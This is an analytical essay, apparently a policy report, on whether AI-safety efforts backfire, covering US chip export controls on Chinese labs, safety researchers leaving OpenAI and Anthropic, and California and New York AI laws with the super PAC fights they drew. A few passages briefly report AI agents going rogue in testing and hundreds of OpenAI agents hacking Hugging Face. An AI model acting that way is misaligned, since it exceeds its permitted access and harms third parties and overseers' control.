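Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. On 3 December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He put the best American open-weight model about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, but they also roughly indicate the gap between the two countries because the strongest open models are Chinese. Neither includes American companies' unreleased models, so the full gap may be larger.

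The small gap alone cannot establish critics' claim that scarcity made Chinese laboratories better, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if those laboratories had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips. Tencent's use of the H20 is also weak evidence. It shows that the rules at the time allowed the sale of a chip good enough to build a competitive model, but Tencent might have built a better one with faster chips.

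If scarce computing power helped Chinese AI companies, losing more of it should do them little harm. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to finish its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the November rule could delay it into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and companies that want a rule relaxed may exaggerate the damage. Still, the expected delays are hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped these companies.

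However, the efficiency argument is partly right. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training). The company says a new design lets the model match others three to four times its size. If so, better engineering made up for some of the missing chips. American laboratories, which have far more chips, can also adopt efficient methods once Chinese laboratories publish them.

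DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips shows both the progress and the limits of Chinese hardware. In December 2026 the company said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already serving substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a much larger project using a version of that chip called the 950DT. The 160,000 chips would provide roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Horinger, because each has about half the processing performance of an H100. The project would also need half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

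Running a trained model on new hardware is easier than training one on it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

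### Distillation

Chinese laboratories have also saved computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. The Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), drew on more than 300 Chinese documents.

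A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Neither account is neutral, because the US government wants to restrict distillation and the developers would rather have credit for their own work.

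Distillation complicates the argument that the controls backfired. Chip shortages make distillation more attractive, so the controls may have encouraged it, but it would also save money for a laboratory with plenty of chips. It cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it leaves the imitator dependent on the company it copies. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and one of The Business Times' sources said their safeguards contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. If distillation did much to close the gap, some of China's recent progress came from access to American models, and the chip controls explain less of it.

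The controls have probably slowed the development of Chinese models overall, though by much less than one would expect from the difference in computing power. The evidence that they sped it up is mainly that impressive models appeared after the controls began.

### American influence

The loss of American influence could matter even if Chinese developers are slower. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if the United States and China stopped all semiconductor trade, a more extreme measure than the present controls. Most of that business would go to countries friendly to the United States. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would together gain $62 billion, while firms in mainland China would gain only $9 billion. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls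 Harm Innovation?* studied about thirty firms and found no sign that the actual controls had harmed innovation.

Huawei has not taken over Nvidia's foreign customers either. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had paused its plans to sell AI chips abroad. A shortage in China leaves it few chips to export.

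Chinese influence has grown more through AI models, which American companies now use, than through chips. Hugging Face links the spread of efficient open-weight models to limits on chips. This is plausible, because a company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can still win users by letting them run its model on their own machines. But companies also publish weights for other reasons. Meta published the weights of its Llama models though it had no shortage of chips, and a newcomer may give its product away to become known. There is no good estimate of how many Chinese models would have stayed closed without the controls.

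### Global risk

Displacement usually moves work from a careful developer to a careless one, but under chip controls largely the same developers switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Changing suppliers does not change how careful they are, so break-even displacement is close to 100%. Replacement was only 63% even in the generous calculation above. If risk rises with the amount of computing power Chinese developers have, the controls have lowered that risk.

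Export controls could still have raised risk in other ways, most plausibly by encouraging open release, because open-weight models are so hard to control. If the controls led developers to release even a few capable models openly that would otherwise have stayed closed, the added danger of misuse might offset some of the benefit of slower training. The models' lag in cybersecurity limits that danger.

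The chips that Chinese companies give up may also go to someone else. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's leading chips fell by 7% in less than a month. Cheaper computing power could help American laboratories move faster. The effect on safety depends on whether those laboratories are more careful than the Chinese companies they replace, which chip counts and benchmark scores don't measure.

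Finally, the controls affect how the two countries treat each other. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is far behind has little reason to take risks, but a capable state that is only somewhat behind a bitter rival may cut corners to catch up. A three-month gap looks more like the second situation. If losing overseas chips doubles the time between Moonshot's releases, the gap could widen enough to discourage such risks, or it could persuade the Chinese government to spend more and test less. After four years of controls, there is good data on chips but almost none on how the government would respond.

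## Where staff go when they leave over safety

Concern about safety can cause researchers to leave an AI laboratory. Some worried researchers start a new company. A board that tries to restrain its company may drive staff to a rival. When cautious employees resign, the people who remain may be less cautious on average.

### Companies that safety concerns helped to create

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google alone to control powerful AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 because they thought it was putting commercial products before safety, according to Lazzaro's *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (2024). They started Anthropic the following year. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched xAI the same year to compete with OpenAI, according to The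 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

Each of the four companies added a competitor, and in most of the formal models more competitors make a race faster or more dangerous. A founder who hopes to reduce risk therefore has to offset that effect by making the new company more careful than the companies its work replaces.

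The break-even formula gives the amount of work the new company must take from its rivals to avoid raising total risk. Suppose each unit of its work adds 1 point of risk and each unit of its rivals' work adds 2. If it does 100 units, it adds 100 points. Each unit it takes from rivals removes 2 points, so it breaks even when it takes 50 units from them. A company that is half as risky per unit of work as its rivals therefore lowers total risk only if more than half of its work replaces theirs.

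OpenAI probably added much more work than it replaced. Its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 helped set off a surge of investment, and Google treated it as an emergency. Google already had strong language models, so similar products would have appeared eventually, but perhaps in less of a hurry.

Anthropic is harder to judge. It lost a contract because it refused the Pentagon's terms, which is better evidence of caution than a mission statement. It also set up a trust whose members have no financial stake and can dismiss directors who neglect the company's mission, although Lazzaro found it unclear how this would work in practice. The company hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safety practices.

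But Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models, and much of its business may add to total AI sales rather than replace its competitors' sales. Early in 2026, the share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic rose by much more than OpenAI's share fell, so most of the growth seems to have come from businesses that kept paying OpenAI or had never paid it. Some of these businesses would have bought more from OpenAI or Google if Anthropic had not existed, so these figures are not enough to determine whether the company passed the break-even point.

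The evidence that xAI added a competitor to the field is stronger than the evidence that the competitor is careful. It built Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre, and had a deal for classified military work when Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms. Safe Superintelligence set out to have no products, so it puts less commercial pressure on its rivals, but outsiders also have little evidence by which to judge its precautions.

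The effect of founding Anthropic also depends on what its founders would otherwise have done. If they had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer AI company, and OpenAI might have been more careful. But they might also have kept losing arguments about safety for several more years.

### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's non-profit board controlled its profit-making arm so that investors would not decide how the company developed AI. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

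Safety was only part of the reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT's release and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Lazzaro reports that two directors who joined after the crisis replied that they had found him "highly forthcoming". Natasha McCauley, another former director, testified in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. She said the board had worried about dishonesty and resistance to oversight when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late.

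Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and three senior researchers resigned the day the board dismissed Altman. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and he spent part of the weekend negotiating at OpenAI's offices. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. It also sought help from Anthropic, whose chief executive refused to discuss a deal that could have merged the two companies.

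Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. According to Courthouse News, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to hire the two men and keep them from founding another AI company or joining Google or xAI.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised every employee a position, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed when Fox Business obtained a copy. By the end of the day, 747 had signed, or 97% of the staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face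 of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The 97% of staff who signed the letter may have done so for reasons other than opposition to more caution. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The signers also complained that the board had never backed up its accusations, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

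Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner and McCauley left the board and Sutskever lost his seat, so only one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman remained. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, when an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Hardly anyone went to Microsoft, but the threat to go was enough, and Microsoft's offer made it believable. According to California Insider, Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors and gave Altman far more leverage, because OpenAI might fall apart if they held out.

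The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman plausibly backfired. Altman would have been chief executive either way, but without the firing, three of the directors most concerned about oversight would have kept their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the new directors as more business-minded.

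However, the crisis showed that the board had less power than it seemed to. Staff and Microsoft overturned its most important decision within a week, so the seats the directors lost may not have given them much power. The board might have fared better if it had explained its reasons, or had acted before the share sale gave employees so much to lose.

### Departures after the crisis

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to Lawfare. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then split up the team and merged it into others, according to *Openness on OpenAI* by Scott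 Aaronson, a computer scientist who was on the team.

By August, eight more safety researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). That autumn OpenAI also closed its AGI readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years. OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell, who had worked on the team, saw none in which she could continue her work.

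The board crisis may have hastened these departures, but it was probably not the only cause. Anthropic's founders had left over similar worries three years earlier. Lazzaro's colleague Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team the resources it had promised. When people leave because a company is becoming less careful, their departure will seem to have caused the change even if it had no effect.

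### Where the leavers went

The table shows what six people who left OpenAI or Anthropic did next.

| Person | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Led similar safety research at Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Planned to study poetry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Agreed to join METR, which assesses AI companies' systems |
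| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Left the industry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Published an essay calling for stricter safeguards |

Sharma wrote that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most (Tech Brew, 2026). Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic (AFP, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026).

Belrose expected a national pause to drive away the researchers who cared least about safety. In this case, people who cared a great deal about it left, and none of the six joined a developer with a reputation for being less careful. If their departures raised risk, it was probably because of what happened at the company they left.

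Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is the simplest to assess, because Anthropic gained roughly what OpenAI lost, and OpenAI can use any safety methods that Anthropic publishes. The move could still have raised total risk if OpenAI was the more dangerous company and needed him more. But he had been struggling to get computing power at OpenAI, so even then he may have achieved more at Anthropic.

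Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, which was becoming too dangerous as its models grew more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

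Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). If the culture is the main problem, his staying might not have changed much. But his job gave him some influence over what the public learned about each new model. To look for harm from his departure, researchers could check whether OpenAI's later safety reports disclose fewer tests or failures than the 12 he wrote.

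### Whether cautious staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and he did not expect governments to regulate the companies in time. He also rejected the argument that a responsible company or country must build the most powerful systems before a less responsible one does, because he thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

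Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. According to the letter, LawZero needs people as well as time. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI also began as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely. If LawZero starts competing with the frontier companies, the break-even rule for new companies would apply to it too.

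Many safety researchers have argued against leaving. When one of them quits, they say, the company hires someone almost as skilled who worries much less about risk. If large numbers had quit years ago, the recent incidents with rogue AI agents might have happened about a year later, but at companies with hardly anyone left to admit to accidents, support regulation or argue for a pause. Staff who stay can also notice and report reckless behaviour, and they talk every day to the colleagues who make models more capable. Benton, who left, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many safety researchers he knew felt caught between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stopped and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continued.

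Supporters of leaving reply that this argument compares the leaver with a replacement and ignores what the leaver does next. Benton thought that politicians would not restrain AI companies while nobody outside could see what the companies were doing, so he chose METR, where he could help show that independent checks are possible. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, whose race scenario Gan later used. Some people who favour leaving think he has done more good outside OpenAI than he could have by staying.

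They also doubt that safety work inside a company always reduces risk. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce higher-rated ones, partly as a safety technique. The technique also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Their opponents answer that nearly all useful safety research has this problem, because researchers have to work on capable systems to learn how to control them. On that view, people who refuse to help build such systems will do little to make them safe.

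### A replacement example

The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Suppose an employee's work and influence lower the company's risk by i points a year, a replacement would lower it by r points, and the employee's next job would lower risk by o points. Leaving then changes total risk by

i − r − o.

The departure backfires if the result is positive. The numbers in the table are invented.

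| Situation | Employee inside (i) | Replacement (r) | Work outside (o) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential, replacement cares little, leaves the field | 10 | 2 | 0 | +8 |
| Influential, replacement cares little, joins an evaluator | 10 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Influential, replacement cares almost as much, joins an evaluator | 10 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Ignored, replacement cares little, joins an evaluator | 3 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
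| Ignored, replacement cares little, leaves the field | 3 | 1 | 0 | +2 |

The same move to an evaluator raises risk in the second row and lowers it in the third only because the replacements differ. An employee whom managers ignore has much less to lose by leaving, but still has to do something useful afterwards. If the employee's work mostly speeds the company up, i may be zero or negative. Even then, leaving achieves nothing if the replacement does the same work just as well.

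There is some evidence on each quantity, but not enough to estimate its size. Leike's struggle for computing power suggests that even the head of a prominent team can have limited influence. But in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests, so people inside were evidently still able to stop at least one release.

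Platformer wrote in 2024 that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after, so the company could probably fill most vacancies, though not necessarily with people who cared as much about safety. A company that publicly loses safety staff may attract applicants who are less worried about safety, while more worried applicants go to Anthropic or METR. Lazzaro thought in 2024 that a reputation for safety was helping Anthropic recruit.

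In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An outside evaluator like METR can publish such findings without worrying about the company's next launch, but the value of its work depends partly on access to information that companies may refuse to share.

### When many people leave together

The formula treats each departure separately, but a large group leaving together may have effects that one departure does not. A company can replace one safety researcher in a few months. If a third of its technical staff left, it would struggle to train its next model, and the delay might do more for safety than the influence they gave up. Bengio's proposal makes most sense as a call for that kind of departure. But safety staff are the most likely to agree with him and might be the only ones to leave, which would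 make the company much less cautious without slowing it down much.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back within days by threatening to leave together, and most of them did not have to resign. Safety researchers could in principle make a similar threat to demand, for example, that a company delay a model until it passes outside tests. If the company agreed, the researchers would also keep their influence inside it.

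But the employees in 2023 had a great advantage because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. LawZero could not afford an offer on that scale. Lazzaro mentions pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers, and at that rate $200 million would pay for 20 of them for one year. Many safety researchers would accept much less, but a non-profit would still find it hard to employ hundreds of them and buy the computing power they need. Staff who build the models also supported the 2023 letter, whereas a threat by a safety team alone would be easier to ignore.

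### What staff records could show

Well-known resignations are a poor sample of the people who leave. Someone who moves to a less careful company for better pay has little reason to publish an essay about it, and news stories rarely cover safety researchers who stay. The eight departures named in Fortune's 2024 report show that OpenAI lost experienced people, but not how many equally cautious people it hired in the same months.

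Job histories could fill part of this gap. A useful study would follow everyone who worked on safety at the main developers, count how many joined and left each year, and record where they went. It could also check whether teams that lost several senior people at about the same time later published less safety research, or reported fewer faults in their models, than similar teams without such losses.

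Even a complete record of staff moves would not settle whether staff should leave over safety, because it would show who replaced whom but not whether managers listened to either person. OpenAI closed both Campbell's team and Leike's while they still had cautious people on them.

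## AI safety laws and the industry's political response

A safety law still binds an AI developer after its cautious staff leave, but it also gives companies a reason to organise against it. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York passed AI safety bills, technology investors set up a campaign fund of more than $100 million, and the Trump administration tried to override state AI laws. If the bills provoked the fund and the federal action, campaigners may have ended up with less regulation than if they had waited.

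### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Outside auditors would have checked the developers every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

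OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that leaving would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support.

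The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, attributes the veto to worries that the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation. In his veto message, though, Newsom called the bill too narrow in one respect, because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53.

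| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |

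SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The largest developers already published safety plans, so the law mainly stops them from quietly dropping or ignoring those plans. Without industry opposition, California would probably have the stronger provisions proposed in 2024. But there is little sign that proposing them led to a weaker law than a modest first bill would have, since the same senator returned with a version that the same governor would sign.

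### New York's RAISE Act and the campaign funds

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former computer engineer. The act requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the penalties (CNBC, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). The maximum fine for a repeat offence fell from $30 million to $3 million.

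While the bill awaited her signature, a group of investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors. Leading the Future opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the weakened version.

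Leading the Future told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows $39 million in the main committee's account on 1 January. The $125 million may include pledges and money that affiliated groups held or had already spent.

Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws. Without that support, he told Rogelberg, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

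However, the industry also had a successful model to copy in Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily on candidates from both parties in 2024. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's main funders, so it had reason to try the same approach with AI. State legislators were also writing hundreds of AI bills on other subjects, such as discrimination and deepfakes. The industry would therefore probably have built a campaign fund without SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, though perhaps later and with different targets.

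Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First, which its founders created explicitly to counter Leading the Future. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026 and is tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million on condition that the money be spent on public education rather than elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift for one purpose frees other money for another. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed Bores.

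### The attempt to override state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject (pre-emption). Republicans first tried this for AI in 2025, when they put a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Alvarez, 2025). That vote came before Leading the Future existed and before either state's law was final, so neither could have caused the attempt.

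In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" to replace 50 state AI regimes (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). House leaders considered adding pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Within weeks Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

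Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them. Officials were also to draft a bill to pre-empt state AI laws, with exceptions for rules on child safety and on governments' own use of AI (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). The attorney general announced the task force to staff in a January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026).

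The order named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. This suggests that the administration would have targeted state AI laws even if nobody had proposed rules on catastrophic risk. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over its AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado gave way in May, before any court had ruled, when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have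 hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original law, which Polis had doubts about when he signed it.

By June the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts and faced opposition from some of Trump's supporters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's could conflict with federal rules. EPIC said the commission had no authority to declare this.

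Attention therefore returned to Congress, where Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, they narrowed the pre-emption and introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would make the largest developers publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new federal official, according to Capitol Releases. The duties depend on how much a developer invests in AI research, according to a statement from Obernolte's office, which would spare smaller companies.

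In return, states could not place new duties on developers covering risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the pre-emption of state law and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

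By December 2026 Congress had not passed a pre-emption law. Democrats won the House in November and take over in January. On 19 November Trahan proposed that the federal rules set only a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. Trump wants a single standard and could veto such a bill, so a long stalemate is possible, and state laws would stay in force during it. However, his June 2026 order on model testing led to something close to a licensing system, so he has not rejected all federal oversight.

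### The primary in New York's 12th district

The industry's treatment of Bores, who wrote a safety law, was clearest in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, a few weeks after he entered the race, and spent about $8 million against him. Stan estimates that Public First spent about $15 million on his side, and Rogelberg puts the total for all the groups that favoured stricter AI rules at $19 million.

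Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." Micah Lasher then beat Bores by 39% to about 35%. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either, and pledged to pursue much the same rules as Bores.

The visible cases suggest that political pressure has not deterred legislators from writing AI safety bills, though deterrence is hard to detect because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* describes how Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his state senate race after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Bores lost his race after Leading the Future attacked him for writing a strict bill, and his loss could still deter others. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such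 spending is partly a signal to other politicians, and Bores warned that it would scare them off. But the attack also brought Bores roughly twice as much money as his opponents spent, so the next legislator to write such a bill might expect financial support too.

Some of Bores's supporters think Leading the Future's attack made him a serious contender. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the group intervened and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Low early polls are normal for a state legislator who has just entered a crowded race, and his support might have grown without the attack. But the attack brought in allies. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen,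 who pledged about $3.5 million, said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates".

The AI money may have mattered little. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. The side that spent more on the AI question lost, and it is unclear whether the other side's $8 million changed the result.

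These interpretations can each be partly true. The attack seems to have raised Bores's profile, largely by drawing in his defenders, but it probably did not decide who won. The result changed little for AI policy because the top two candidates had supported the same law, though Bores might have worked harder than Lasher will on a federal version. On the evidence so far, Leading the Future removed one effective advocate but did not gain a vote in Congress.

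### The wider elections

By win count, both networks did very well in the primaries. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

These records are weak evidence of influence, because both networks mostly backed likely winners. Jessica Steinmann, one of Leading the Future's early successes in Texas, already had Trump's endorsement, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates in 2026 won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

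Before November's general election, the AI groups grew more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The table shows what happened in five competitive seats, using results from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

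| Seat | Network and its position | Approximate spending | General-election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham | $4–5 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2 | Public First, for Rhett Marques in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8 | Public First, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |
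| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

All five named candidates are Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress that year, so party probably explains these results better than AI does. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the year.

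### Which rules survived

Elections affect AI risk mainly through the laws that follow, so what happens to each measure is a better test of their effect than the number of seats won.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed |
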